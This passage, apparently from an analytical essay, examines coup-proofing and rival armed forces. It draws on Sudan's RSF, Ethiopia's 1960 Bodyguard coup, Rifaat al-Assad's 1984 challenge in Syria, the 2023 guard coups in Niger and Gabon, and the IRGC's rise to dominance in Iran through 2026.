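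No reliable total exists for the war's dead. *War-time mortality in Sudan*, by researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimates that 61,202 people died from all causes in Khartoum State from April 2023 to June 2024, with a 95% interval from 22,286 to 209,151. It attributes 26,024 of those deaths to violence.

The conflict monitor ACLED counted about 19,000 violent deaths across Sudan in 2025, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more than 70,000. Paola Vesco and colleagues explain the gap in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). ACLED takes the lowest figure when its sources disagree and includes only deaths it can tie to a particular incident. Uppsala also accepts totals for a whole area or period, so it included the Yale estimate for El Fasher. ACLED's figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

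The UN Human Rights Office confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes (allAfrica, *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes*, 2026). On 1 December Global Rift put the number of displaced people at about 14 million, including about 4.5 million abroad, but gave no source for the figure.

### Was coup-proofing the cause?

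De Bruin's general finding that counterweights raise the risk of civil war after a coup attempt fits Sudan, but other explanations deserve a hearing.

The RSF may not have been mainly a defence against coups. *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan’s Meteoric Descent* describes it as a cheap way to fight rebels, and Bashir might have created something like it for Darfur even if he had trusted his generals. But the RSF had largely beaten the Darfur rebels by the end of 2015, so the 2017 decision to give it its own law and have it report directly to the president makes more sense as protection against the army and NISS.

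Foreign sponsorship explains much of the RSF's wealth and probably some of its staying power, but it is less convincing as the cause of its break with the army. The UAE, Hemedti's closest partner, backed the talks that led to the framework agreement, and about a week after the signing Emirati companies made a preliminary deal for a $6 billion port in Sudan. The Gulf states had also paid for a smaller contingent of regular Sudanese soldiers in Yemen, and that contingent did not become a private army. Foreign money made the RSF independent because the RSF was already a separate force with its own commander.

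Inequality between the regions helps explain who joined the RSF and why the dispute over merging it into the army was so bitter. Most of the army's senior officers come from the Nile valley, and its leaders treated Hemedti as an upstart from the periphery. But the RSF hardly represents the neglected regions, since it became known for attacking other Darfuris. Inequality had also contributed to rebellions for decades, but mostly far from the capital. This war began in Khartoum, where the RSF was already established because Bashir had favoured it and Burhan had then made it a partner.

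Both generals were ambitious, and under different men the two forces might have kept the peace for longer. But ambitious deputies are common, and a ruler can usually dismiss one. Popular uprisings also ended military governments in Sudan in 1964 and 1985, when the country had many ambitious officers and regional grievances. Neither uprising led to a war between two armies in the capital, and at the time no second force came close to matching the army. By 2023 the two forces were about equal. Böhmelt and Pilster found the fewest coup attempts at that balance, but in Sudan it also meant that neither side could remove the other without a war.

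The fate of NISS suggests why the source of the RSF's income mattered. Under Bashir, NISS also had armed units and extensive businesses. After 2019 the new authorities made it give up its armed operations department and economic assets, and a mutiny by some of its men in January 2020 lasted about a day. Its businesses were largely inside Sudan, in sectors such as telecommunications, where the army could take over the regulator and the seats on company boards. Hemedti's money came from gold in a region his men controlled and from foreign governments, and Burhan could not take over either source by decree.

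## When the guard turns on the ruler: Ethiopia 1960 and Syria 1984

The RSF abandoned Bashir once it had its own money and foreign partners. A guard that still depends on the ruler for money can be just as dangerous, because it is armed and already at the palace. In December 1960, Ethiopia's Imperial Bodyguard tried to overthrow Emperor Haile Selassie. In 1984, Syria's Defense Companies, the main force protecting President Hafez al-Assad, moved on Damascus on behalf of his younger brother. Other troops blocked the guard both times. No other force blocked the guards in Niger and Gabon in 2023, and both presidents fell.

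### The Bodyguard and the Neway brothers

The Imperial Bodyguard was an infantry division of nine battalions, based in Addis Ababa and separate from the regular army. Some of its men had fought in the Korean War. Its commander in 1960 was Brigadier General Mengistu Neway.

The idea of a coup came from Mengistu's younger brother Germame, a civil servant who had studied in the United States. As a district governor, Germame encouraged people to build roads, bridges and schools, until local landlords pressed for his removal. The government moved him to Jijiga, in the east, where he found even worse poverty. He then persuaded Mengistu that the Bodyguard could take power.

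The brothers recruited Colonel Workineh Gebeyehu, the emperor's chief of security, and Brigadier General Tsege Dibu, the police commissioner. Country Studies' *The Attempted Coup of 1960 and Its Aftermath* also includes a handful of radical intellectuals among the leaders. The plot therefore had leaders in the Bodyguard, the security service and the police, all of which might have defended the emperor against the army, but it had no senior army commander. According to Abebe's *“Invisible Hands” of the USA, UAR and USSR* (2025), Mengistu later told his interrogators that only he, Germame and Workineh had known the secret. Keeping the circle so small made the plot harder to betray, but it meant the plotters had to win over the army after they had acted.

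About a year before the coup, Workineh told an Israeli military adviser that the emperor feared an army march on the capital. He asked the adviser to mark the city's weak points on a map and suggest how the Bodyguard could defend them. The same information would be useful for carrying out a coup, and investigators found the map among Workineh's belongings after the coup failed.

*Failed Coup of 1960* reports that the emperor's intelligence service had noticed possible trouble in the Bodyguard before he left for Brazil, but that he trusted the army to stay loyal if anything happened. He had also told Germame to go back to Jijiga, which may be why the plotters acted when they did, before they had finished preparing.

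### Five days in December

On the evening of 13 December, the plotters invited ministers and other dignitaries, including Prime Minister Abebe Aregai, to an emergency meeting at the Guenete Leul Palace and took them hostage. Workineh's men occupied the central bank, the finance ministry and the radio station. Bodyguard troops surrounded the army's bases in and around the capital, seized the telephone exchanges before dawn and closed the airport.

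By the end of Wednesday the plotters held most of the imperial family. Crown Prince Asfa Wossen read a proclamation on the radio, possibly under duress. In it he announced a new government under himself and complained that Ethiopia was falling behind the newly independent African states. The plotters chose Ras Imru, a cousin of the emperor with a reputation for honesty and reform, as prime minister. Their choice for chief of staff was Mulugeta Buli, a former Bodyguard commander who was popular in the army, but he had refused the post and was now one of their hostages.

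That afternoon Mengistu received student leaders at the Bodyguard's headquarters. According to Marcus (2007), he called the captive officials "lice", and the student leaders liked what they heard. Students then demonstrated in favour of the new government. The plotters hoped this would win over army units, and they waited about a day to see whether it would.

Loyal commanders made better use of the day. Major General Merid Mengesha, the chief of staff, and the nobleman Asrate Kassa won the support of a tank squadron and the air force, both within reach of the capital. They flew in about 1,000 soldiers from the provinces. They also distributed leaflets signed by Abuna Basilios, the patriarch of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church, which condemned the rebels as enemies of religion and called for loyalty to the emperor.

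On Thursday the plotters tried to draw Merid into talks through Ras Imru and the American ambassador, partly to avoid an air attack. Merid refused. Fighting broke out that afternoon, and the army and air force slowly drove back the outnumbered Bodyguard. Most residents of the capital sided with the loyalists. Before the plotters abandoned the city, Germame and others machine-gunned the hostages in the palace, killing fifteen, including the prime minister and Mulugeta Buli.

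Loyal troops had retaken the capital by Saturday 17 December, when Haile Selassie returned via Liberia and Asmara. Tsege had died in the fighting, and Workineh had killed himself. A week later soldiers surrounded the Neway brothers near the town of Mojo. Germame killed himself, and the government hanged Mengistu in March 1961.

The official count was at least 300 dead, many of them civilians caught in the street fighting. Christopher Clapham, whose 1968 article *The Ethiopian Coup d'Etat of December 1960* is one of the main accounts, thought this was probably too low. A Kenyan newspaper, the East African Standard, reported about 2,000 dead and wounded.

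Abebe argues that the United States encouraged the coup because Haile Selassie had accepted a large Soviet loan in 1959. His main evidence is Mengistu's testimony that the American ambassador had promised the plotters support before they acted. But Mengistu was a prisoner facing execution and had reason to exaggerate his foreign backing, and the ambassador's repeated visits to the plotters could also have been attempts to mediate. According to another account, the ambassador authorised a message from loyal forces to the emperor. American support for the coup remains unproven, and any such support won over no important army commander.

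### Why the guardsmen stopped fighting

The commitment problem gave the guardsmen no reason to resist, because their commander, Mengistu, led the coup. He could order them into the streets regardless of what they thought of the emperor.

He also misled the ordinary guardsmen, many of whom believed they were fighting for Haile Selassie and lost heart when they learned that they were fighting against him. Their loyalty to the emperor did not prevent the plot, because while he was abroad they could not easily tell whether their orders served him. The patriarch's leaflets helped persuade undecided troops and civilians to side with the emperor.

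The regular army counterbalanced the Bodyguard. Mengistu did not command the army, which had aircraft as well as troops in the provinces whom the Bodyguard could not surround.

The plotters might still have won if they had acted faster. They held the radio station and the crown prince, and they had surrounded the army's bases in the capital before most officers knew what was happening. In Singh's terms, they began to "make a fact", but then they let Merid show other commanders that he was still free and preparing to fight.

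### The army after the rescue

The army's victory left the emperor dependent on it. The Bodyguard survived, but army officers now knew that they had kept the emperor on the throne. For the next decade he tried to keep them content, and each attempt made them more aware of their power.

Favours of this kind raise *S*, the value of a unit's position under the ruler, in the earlier rule for when a unit resists. But the army could threaten to withhold its protection and so ask for more each time. Haile Selassie had relied on the army to check the Bodyguard, and after 1960 he had no force strong enough to check the army.

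In January 1974 soldiers at Negele Borana mutinied. By March the prime minister was out of office, and on 12 September the armed forces deposed the emperor. The army's position explains only part of the revolution. Students, teachers, workers and taxi drivers had also protested in the streets in February, and Marcus traces the student movement back to the meeting with Mengistu in 1960. But when the emperor faced mass protest, he could turn only to the officers who were abandoning him.

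### The Defense Companies

Hafez al-Assad had several forces that could check one another, as Quinlivan stressed in his study of Syria, but the Defense Companies, commanded by his brother Rifaat, had grown much larger than the rest. According to *The Syrian Army* (Holliday 2013), at their height they made up a third of Syria's land forces, with twelve elite brigades of armour, special forces and artillery. About 90% of the men were Alawites, many chosen for their tribal links to the president.

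Estimates of the Companies' strength vary, but a common figure is 55,000 men in 1982. Syrian brigades in 2011 had between 2,500 and 3,500 soldiers, so twelve brigades of that size would have had 30,000 to 42,000. The 55,000 figure may include reserves and support units, or it may be exaggerated.

The Companies had modern T-72 tanks, rocket launchers, attack helicopters and their own air defences. Their headquarters was at the Mezzeh air base on the edge of Damascus. Regular divisions were supposed to fight Israel, but Rifaat's men could reach the presidential palace and the broadcasting stations within the hour. They had also taken the leading part in crushing the Muslim Brotherhood's uprising, which ended in 1982 with much of the city of Hama destroyed.

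Like a Saudi prince in command of the National Guard, Rifaat depended on the regime but could gain if only its ruler fell.

### November 1983

Hafez had a heart attack in mid-November 1983. Abdul Halim Khaddam, then the foreign minister, writes in his memoirs that he called in the army's chief of staff, Hikmat al-Shihabi, as soon as he reached the hospital, to guard against surprises (Al Majalla's *Killings and corruption*). Rifaat arrived while they were talking and asked why Syria needed foreign doctors. Khaddam was Rifaat's rival, so his account of him calls for some caution.

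The president named a committee to run the country while he recovered, and did not include Rifaat. New Lines Magazine's *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria* describes a committee of five that included Khaddam.

Many senior officers turned to Rifaat anyway. The journalist Patrick Seale writes in his biography of Hafez that they feared the president would not recover, and that Rifaat's victory over the Muslim Brotherhood counted in his favour (cited in The New Arab's *Syria's Rifaat al-Assad, the 'butcher of Hama', dies at 88*). Posters of Rifaat in uniform went up around Damascus. Officers who backed him at this point may not have thought themselves disloyal, since they were choosing a successor to a man who seemed to be dying.

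News of the president's health therefore shaped what the generals expected of one another, much as a radio broadcast does in an ordinary coup. While Hafez seemed likely to die, each general had reason to expect the others to join Rifaat, but once Hafez began to recover, each had reason to expect them to return to him.

Rifaat had less support in the ruling Baath Party than among these officers. Khaddam recalls that in 1982 Hafez asked the party's leaders to write down their choice for vice-president, expecting most of them to name his brother. Hafez never raised the matter again after the count.

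### The standoff of 1984

In February 1984 Rifaat positioned the Defense Companies around Damascus. Country Studies' *1982 - 1987 Political Developments*, part of a Library of Congress series, reports skirmishes and shots near the presidential palace. Other accounts place the most dangerous confrontation on 30 and 31 March, when tens of thousands of soldiers with armoured vehicles faced one another in the capital. The table combines Holliday's and Country Studies' accounts of the forces involved.

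| Force | Commander and ties to the president | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Companies | Rifaat al-Assad, brother | Rifaat |
| Special Forces | Ali Haydar, from the same tribe as the president's in-laws | President |
| Third Division | Shafiq Fayyad, first cousin | President |
| Republican Guard | Adnan Makhlouf, first cousin of the president's wife | President |
| First Division | Ibrahim Safi, Alawite general | President |
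| Seventh and Ninth Divisions | Hikmat Ibrahim, Alawite general, commanded the Ninth | Briefly Rifaat, then the president |

Kinship alone cannot explain who fought for whom, because the president had relatives on both sides, and Fayyad's son had even married Rifaat's daughter. Rank and rivalry probably mattered more. Haydar and Fayyad were already powerful, and under Rifaat they would have had to serve a competitor with a far larger force, so their *J* in the decision rule was low.

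Hafez could also reach individual unit commanders directly, through what Holliday describes as a personal chain of command. This made the Syrian army slow to react in battle, but in 1984 it meant that no general between Hafez and a division could block the president's orders.

Rifaat never ordered an all-out attack. Seale writes that Hafez talked him out of it. Neither brother could have wanted Alawite units to fight each other, since the regime drew its most trusted officers from that minority. Rifaat had also missed his best opportunity, in November, when Hafez was in hospital and the generals expected him to die.

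### Removing Rifaat without a battle

On 11 March Hafez appointed three vice-presidents and placed Rifaat second on the list, between Khaddam and a party official. The post formally brought Rifaat closer to the succession, but he had to share it with a declared opponent.

It did not satisfy him. In early May the president had a relapse. Country Studies reports that the Defense Companies surrounded the radio and television stations in Damascus and put surface-to-air missiles on the mountain above the city. They fought the Special Forces for a week in Latakia, in the Alawites' home province, and nine officers and about 200 soldiers died. Some accounts of the crisis record no deaths, perhaps because they cover only the confrontation in Damascus.

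At the end of May, after a reconciliation meeting of the Alawite clans, Hafez sent Rifaat to Moscow on a diplomatic mission. Because Haydar and Fayyad were sent too, Rifaat could leave without admitting defeat, and his men had less reason to fear an attack by his rivals while he was away. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hafez Assad, back in control in Syria, takes measures to cut power of rivals*, written that August, reported that the rival forces had left Damascus and that most of those sent to Moscow were back in their old jobs. Rifaat had gone on to Switzerland instead of returning to his.

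By most accounts Rifaat left with a large payment, which made exile easier to accept. He became a rich businessman in Europe. In 2020 a French court convicted him of laundering embezzled Syrian public funds.

While Rifaat was abroad, Hafez sent the Defence Companies' reserves home and removed a missile battalion and an intelligence bureau from the force. He retired or transferred officers who had taken sides too eagerly, and he purged Rifaat's allies from the party leadership. When Rifaat came back in November 1984, he no longer commanded the Companies. He tried to pass the command to a brother-in-law, but Hafez chose Hikmat Ibrahim, whose division had wavered earlier in the year.

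Many of the men went to the Republican Guard and the Special Forces. The rest formed the 569th Division, which later became the Fourth Division and remained one of the regime's main protectors. After the 2011 uprising it could still field some 18,000 personnel, according to Jusoor's *Power in the Shadows*. Hafez had thus kept most of the weapons and soldiers while breaking the soldiers' tie to his brother. Rifaat remained a vice-president in name until 1998.

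### Niger and Gabon, 2023

Mahamadou Issoufou, president of Niger from 2011 to 2021, had General Tchiani turn the presidential guard into a heavily armed force. His successor, Mohamed Bazoum, inherited the guard and its commander. ADF reports that Bazoum cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700, began examining its budget, and reportedly planned to retire Tchiani within days of the coup.

The cuts did not make Bazoum safer, because he lived inside the guard's base in Niamey, where 700 men could hold him as easily as 2,000. Tchiani still commanded the guard, and its men detained Bazoum on 26 July 2023.

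The army could have attacked, but its chief of staff, Abdou Sidikou Issa, announced that it supported the coup. He said he feared for the president's life, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa's three waves of coups*. He may have been sincere, but this was also a convenient reason to join the side that seemed to be winning. Bazoum had weakened his position in the army three months earlier by dismissing the previous chief of staff, Salifou Mody. An adviser to Bazoum said that Mody then helped rally the military behind Tchiani, who made him vice-president of the junta.

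Gabon's coup followed on 30 August, shortly after the authorities declared President Ali Bongo the winner of a disputed election. General Brice Clotaire Oligui Nguema, the commander of the presidential guard, took power without opposition from the army. He had been close to Ali Bongo's father, the previous president, and International IDEA notes that observers saw the coup as a purge within the ruling elite. Oligui Nguema later won a presidential election with 90% of the vote, according to Index on Censorship.

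### How often do guards lead coups?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable worldwide count of coups by presidential guards. The Institute for Security Studies counts successful coups in six African countries since 2021, and attributes those in Guinea, Niger and Gabon to elite presidential guards. But the soldiers who took power in Guinea belonged to a special forces unit, so a stricter count is two countries out of six.

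A second list, in the Institute for Security Studies' *Are civil-military relations spurring recent coups in West Africa?*, is less reliable. It names Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012, Gambia in 2014, Burkina Faso in 2015 and Gabon in 2023 as coups that presidential guards instigated. But in Gambia the guards defeated the attack on State House, although a former guard commander had led it, and in Mali the soldiers who protected the president opposed the coup.

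Matthews estimates that plotters capture the leader in about 56% of coup attempts where there is no presidential guard and 28% where there is one. He excludes coups that the guard itself plotted.

Matthews also puts a coup's chance of success at 84% if the plotters capture the leader and 25% if they do not. Combining his figures gives a rough chance of success without a guard of

0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58,

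and of about 0.42 with a loyal one. Five coup attempts by other soldiers would then bring an average of 2.9 successes against rulers without guards and 2.1 against rulers with them. Suppose a guard also launches one coup of its own for every five by others, and captures the leader at the start. That adds 0.84 successes, which cancels the benefit. The sum mixes estimates from separate statistical models, so the ratio of one to five is only approximate. But it shows that guards need not turn on rulers very often to be a poor bargain.

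### A force to balance the guard

Haile Selassie and Hafez al-Assad each had other forces able and willing to fight the guard. Niger's regular army was much larger than its presidential guard, but this did little to help Bazoum once the army's commanders had decided not to attack. Four cases cannot prove that a balancing force determines the outcome, particularly as both failed plots were also badly timed.

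The ruler's presence in the capital helped in Syria but not in Niger. Hafez was ill but could still give orders and meet his brother. Bazoum was at home, so he was a prisoner within minutes. Haile Selassie's absence made it easier for Mengistu to start the coup, but it also prevented Mengistu from capturing the emperor and making him resign on the radio. Rulers seem safest from their guards when they are out of the guards' reach and can still talk to everybody else.

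The rulers also differed in personal authority. Guardsmen in Addis Ababa stopped fighting when they learned that the emperor was on the other side, and Syrian generals returned to Hafez once they expected him to live. Bazoum had been president for little more than two years, and the commander of his guard owed his post to somebody else. Bazoum might have done as Hafez did with the Companies, getting the commander out of the country before cutting the force. Instead, he cut the force while its commander still controlled access to his house.

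How strong should the balancing force be? As an invented example, suppose an army on its own has a 5% chance of rebelling each year and always wins if it does. The ruler adds a guard, which also has a 5% chance of rebelling, independently of the army. If either force can defeat the other 70% of the time, and the ruler falls whenever both rebel, the yearly risk of being overthrown is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05² ≈ 3.1%.

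If the guard is so strong that it beats a rebellious army 95% of the time, while a loyal army can stop the guard only 10% of the time, the risk is about 4.8%. That is almost as high as with no guard, and nearly all of it comes from the guard itself. A shared grievance would raise the risk under both arrangements, because the two forces would be more likely to rebel together.

A commander who has saved the ruler can later threaten him. After 1984 Ali Haydar's Special Forces were larger, and the president had strong reason to be grateful to them. In the mid-1990s Haydar objected to the plan for Bashar, Hafez's son, to succeed Hafez. Hafez had him arrested in July 1994, then moved six of Haydar's regiments into two new divisions under other commanders. In *The Succession Struggle in Damascus*, Zisser (1995) called the arrest a major development in a regime whose top officials rarely changed.

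## Iran: a parallel army that came to dominate the state

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) began in 1979 as a counterweight to the Shah's army, which the revolutionaries had inherited. By the summer of 2026, its present and former commanders still held many of the most powerful posts in Tehran, and they had reportedly helped choose the supreme leader, whom they were supposed to obey. The IRGC has never attacked the ruler, as Ethiopia's Bodyguard did, or marched on the capital, as Syria's Defense Companies did.

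### An army the revolutionaries did not trust

The Shah's army had supported the monarchy for decades, and in 1953 it helped overthrow Mosaddegh and restore the Shah to power. The followers of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution, feared that its officers would attempt another coup. Gasiorowski (2002), in *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics*, estimates that 60% of armed forces personnel deserted during the uprising. The new government executed about 85 officers and men in the first half of 1979, and by July 1980 it had dismissed 8,000 to 10,000 officers.

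Some left-wing groups wanted to abolish the army. Khomeini kept it, but on 22 April 1979 he ordered the creation of the IRGC, which chose its members more for loyalty to the revolution than for military training.

The *Iran Constitution* gives the two forces different duties. Under Article 143, the regular army, known as the Artesh, guards the country's independence and territory. Article 150 maintains the IRGC to guard "the Revolution and its achievements", and a force with that duty may form its own opinion of what the revolution needs. The division is not clear-cut, because Article 143 also makes the army responsible for the order of the Islamic Republic, and Article 150 leaves the limits of the IRGC's duties to ordinary law. Article 150 also does not mention the supreme leader, the cleric who heads the state.

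A September 1982 law (in Iran Data Portal's *Constitution of the Revolutionary Guards*, 1982) tied the force more closely to the leader. He commands it, appoints and dismisses its commander-in-chief, and places a cleric at each rank to supervise decisions. The law also bars the Guards from acting as a political party and their members from joining one.

### The Nojeh plot

The most serious known plot against the new government centred on the Nojeh air base near Hamadan, in western Iran. Its military leader was Mohammad Baqir Bani-Amiri, a retired gendarmerie colonel. Shahpour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last prime minister, supported it from Paris with money that came mostly from Iraq. Gasiorowski's account relies on long interviews with surviving plotters, who were enemies of the government, but he checked their stories against one another.

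The plotters expected most of the regular forces to join them, so they planned mainly to fight the IRGC and the revolutionary committees, which policed neighbourhoods. They paid tribes to stage revolts that would draw Guards away from Tehran. About 300 paratroopers would then seize the base, and pilots would take off from it to bomb Khomeini's home and several IRGC bases. A sonic boom over Tehran would signal commandos to capture the television station.

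By July 1980 the plot included 700 to 750 soldiers and police and at least 300 civilians. This fits Quinlivan's argument that officers who expect to fight a parallel force must recruit more conspirators. Bani-Amiri was also paying two members of the IRGC's intelligence branch, so plotters could infiltrate the parallel force itself.

At about 10 p.m. on 9 July, a small group of Guards from Hamadan set up a checkpoint near the base and began arresting paratroopers as they arrived. The pilots turned back, and the units in Tehran never got their signal. This was closer to a foiled plot than to a coup attempt as Powell and Thyne define it, because the plotters had not yet seized anything.

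It is still unclear how the Guards knew where to go. The government said one of the pilots had confessed early that morning to Ali Khamenei, then Tehran's Friday prayer leader. The surviving plotters blame two colleagues who telephoned Paris that evening and gave away the time and place. Gasiorowski doubts both stories, because a morning confession would have given the authorities twelve hours to prepare a much larger operation, and the calls came only about three hours before the first arrests.

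An American official wrote the next day that Iran had been tracking the plot for about a month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The authorities may have known that something was coming, but Gasiorowski thinks they cannot have known the essentials before 9 July, because they left the plot's leaders undisturbed at their headquarters. It is therefore uncertain whether the plot was discovered because of its size.

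The government arrested 284 of the participants and executed 144. It dismissed another 2,000 to 4,000 people from the armed forces over the next few months, and radicals demanded a stronger IRGC to prevent further plots. After Iraq invaded in September, the government released many of the imprisoned pilots to fight.

### From guard to second army

The war with Iraq lasted until 1988 and gave the IRGC a reason to acquire the full range of conventional forces. CIA's *The Iranian Armed Forces* (1984), a secret assessment by a hostile government's intelligence agency, describes this expansion. The Guards formed an armoured division in late 1981 and artillery units in mid-1982. Their naval units took over the patrol of Iran's coasts in February 1983, and some of their men were reportedly learning to fly jet fighters in Syria. They also commanded the Basij, a volunteer militia formed in late 1979,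 which supplied much of the manpower for mass infantry attacks.

The table compares the size of the forces. The 1980 figures come from the CIA's *Iran* and the 1984 figures from the later assessment. Among the recent figures, the one for the Artesh comes from *Constrained Shield* (Little, 2026), a paper by an American colonel at the command that fought Iran in 2026. The IRGC figure comes from Modern.az, an Azerbaijani news site that cites unnamed foreign sources, and the Basij figure comes from USIP's *Iran's Military Might*.

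| Date | Artesh | IRGC | Basij |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 240,000 | no reliable figure | newly formed |
| July 1984 | 300,000 | 100,000–150,000 | over 500,000 |
| Recent estimates | about 420,000 | about 190,000 | 90,000 active, up to 1 million if mobilised |

The Artesh has always had more full-time personnel, but the IRGC gets more money. Rome (2023), in *Arming the Revolution*, added up the lines of Iran's published budgets for an American think tank. The IRGC's share of defence spending rose from 23% in 2013 to 28% in 2021, while the Artesh's stayed between 13% and 15%. If the IRGC received 28% for 190,000 people and the Artesh 14% for 420,000, the IRGC had

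(28 / 190) / (14 / 420) ≈ 4.4

times as much per member. This is only a rough comparison, since the IRGC's money also pays for the Basij and for missiles, and the headcounts are not from 2021. Global Voices' *Iran's military spending surge* (2024) gives higher shares, 27% in 2019 and 37% in 2023, but they come from a different measure and cannot extend Rome's series.

Official budgets also leave out much military spending. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, puts Iran's military spending at $7.4 billion in 2025 but notes that oil revenue pays for parts of the missile and drone programmes outside the budget. The opposition outlet Iran International reports that the 2025–26 budget assigned the armed forces oil worth $12.4 billion, more than SIPRI's entire figure. Rome points out that Iran routinely misses its oil revenue targets, so the armed forces may have received less.

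The two forces' bases follow the same pattern as in Saudi Arabia. In 1984 nearly all the army's units were at the front, while the IRGC kept security forces in Tehran and other large cities. Carl (2025), in *The Iranian Armed Forces*, describes a similar layout four decades later, with about 50 Artesh brigades, many of them near the western and eastern borders, and 32 IRGC provincial units spread across the places where most Iranians live. A naval reorganisation in 2007 gave the IRGC the lead in the Persian Gulf and left the Artesh the Gulf of Oman and the Caspian.

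The CIA concluded from this in 1984 that no coup could succeed unless large numbers of Guards took part or stood aside, and that the Guards would probably matter more than the army in any struggle over who succeeded Khomeini. It also expected the government to merge the IRGC's combat units with the regular forces after the war, which never happened. When Khomeini died in 1989, Ali Khamenei succeeded him without such a struggle.

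### Building sites, oil and a letter to the president

After the war, President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani gave the IRGC's engineers a large part in rebuilding the country. *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state* (Jalilvand, 2026) argues that Rafsanjani also hoped business would keep the Guards out of politics. Instead, business gave them a source of power that elected governments found hard to control. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, himself a former Guard, favoured their companies after 2005, and they took over projects that foreign firms abandoned because of sanctions.

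Sanctions also made smuggling valuable. The IRGC built networks to sell oil in secret, which hid the money from American officials and from Iran's own ministries. By some estimates, its affiliated companies account for about half of the country's oil wealth, although Jalilvand considers the data too poor to estimate the IRGC's share of the whole economy. He concludes that the state now depends on revenue that the Guards collect. The IRGC became one of the state's main collectors, unlike Sudan's RSF, which used its own income to break away from the state.

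Its commanders entered politics more openly in July 1999, during student protests in Tehran. Twenty-four of them signed a letter to President Mohammad Khatami, an elected reformist. They accused him of betraying the revolution, warned that their patience was running out and threatened to act on their own if he did not crush the protests, according to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank openly hostile to the Iranian government.

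Khatami stayed in office, and soldiers did not have to act against him. The letter did not visibly harm the signatories' careers. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf became head of the national police the next year, and Mohammad Ali Jafari became commander of the IRGC in 2007.

Izadi (2026), in *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger*, argues that Iran was never an "IRGC state" before the war and the takeover of 2026. She counts at least thirteen public statements by Khomeini and Khamenei against military involvement in politics between 1979 and 2014. Such repeated warnings suggest that the Guards did not always listen, and presidential candidates accused them of interfering in the elections of 2005 and 2009. But Ali Khamenei could still sideline or dismiss senior Guards figures. He kept Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the IRGC for 16 years, away from the most important decisions, and he dismissed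 its intelligence chief, Hossein Taeb, in 2022.

### The succession of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Their first strikes killed Ali Khamenei and the IRGC's commander, Mohammad Pakpour. Under Article 111 of the constitution, a council made up of the president, the head of the judiciary and one cleric takes over until the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, appoints a new leader.

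In March the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, a cleric who had never held high religious office but had joined the IRGC in 1987 and worked with its commanders for years from his father's office. The Institute for the Study of War writes that Jafari, Ghalibaf, Taeb and Ahmad Vahidi, the IRGC's new commander, pressed Assembly members to choose him and threatened some of them and their families. It relies on press reports, including one from IranWire, a site run by Iranian exiles. Farzan Sabet of the Geneva Graduate Institute mentions similar allegations in *Guards consolidating power in Mojtaba Khamenei's Iran* (Williams, 2026). The threats remain allegations, but there is wide agreement that Mojtaba had the Guards' support.

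President Masoud Pezeshkian soon found that he had little control. He apologised to neighbouring countries for Iranian strikes and said that the armed forces had been acting on their own after losing their leaders. He withdrew the apology after the IRGC publicly criticised him. In April the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced that the Strait of Hormuz would reopen to commercial ships, but the IRGC declared it closed the next day.

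These reversals took place in public, so they are better evidence than reports of private dealings. Kamiar writes in *Iran's Revolutionary Guards tighten grip on power as civilian leadership sidelined* that Vahidi and other commanders forced Pezeshkian in March to appoint Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, a former Guard, as secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. The appointment is not in dispute, but the article draws heavily on the Institute for the Study of War, American intelligence and Iran International, all of which have reasons to portray Iran's civilian government as powerless.

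In early August Mojtaba Khamenei confirmed Vahidi as IRGC commander and put Taeb in charge of the Basij. He made Ali Abdollahi, another IRGC officer, chief of the Armed Forces General Staff, which coordinates the IRGC and the Artesh. Abdollahi also kept command of the headquarters that runs joint operations, with orders to merge it with the General Staff. Rezaei, whom the elder Khamenei had kept at a distance, had by then become the new leader's military adviser and secretary of the Supreme National Security Council.

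### Military rule with a cleric in front?

Damon Golriz, a researcher in The Hague, believes that the Guards now govern Iran. He calls Mojtaba Khamenei a "purely decorative figure" who gives them ideological cover (Farhadi, 2026, in *Iran*). Faraj Sarkohi, an Iranian writer living in Germany, disagrees in the same article. He accepts that generals have taken over strategic command during the war, but thinks the state still rests on the clergy and on *velayat-e faqih*, the doctrine that a leading Islamic jurist should rule.

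Sarkohi's view helps explain why the commanders reportedly put pressure on the Assembly of Experts instead of trying to rule without it. They needed a cleric chosen by other clerics, because the IRGC's law requires its members to believe in the jurist's authority. Abolishing the leadership would have removed the legal basis for the commanders' own positions.

But the Guards can need clerical authority without being restrained by it. A better test of the leader's control is whether he can refuse them something important or dismiss a commander whom the others want to keep. Ali Khamenei's removal of Taeb shows that he could dismiss a powerful officer. The August decrees are much weaker evidence of his son's authority, because they promoted men who had helped him to power, and he might have made the same appointments whether he was in charge or taking orders.

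Divisions among the Guards may also give Mojtaba some influence. Arash Azizi of Yale University told Williams that the IRGC is too decentralised to be described as a single organisation controlling Iran, although networks of Guards hold much of the country's military and economic power. Ghalibaf has favoured negotiations with the United States, while Vahidi has opposed compromise. When the commanders disagree, each side has reason to seek the leader's support, much as rival generals once sought Hafez al-Assad's.

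Pezeshkian's government plainly did not control the armed forces in the spring of 2026, but calling Iran a "military dictatorship" goes a little too far. The leader most likely governs in partnership with a group of IRGC commanders, whom he cannot replace as easily as he would like.

### A takeover that needs no coup

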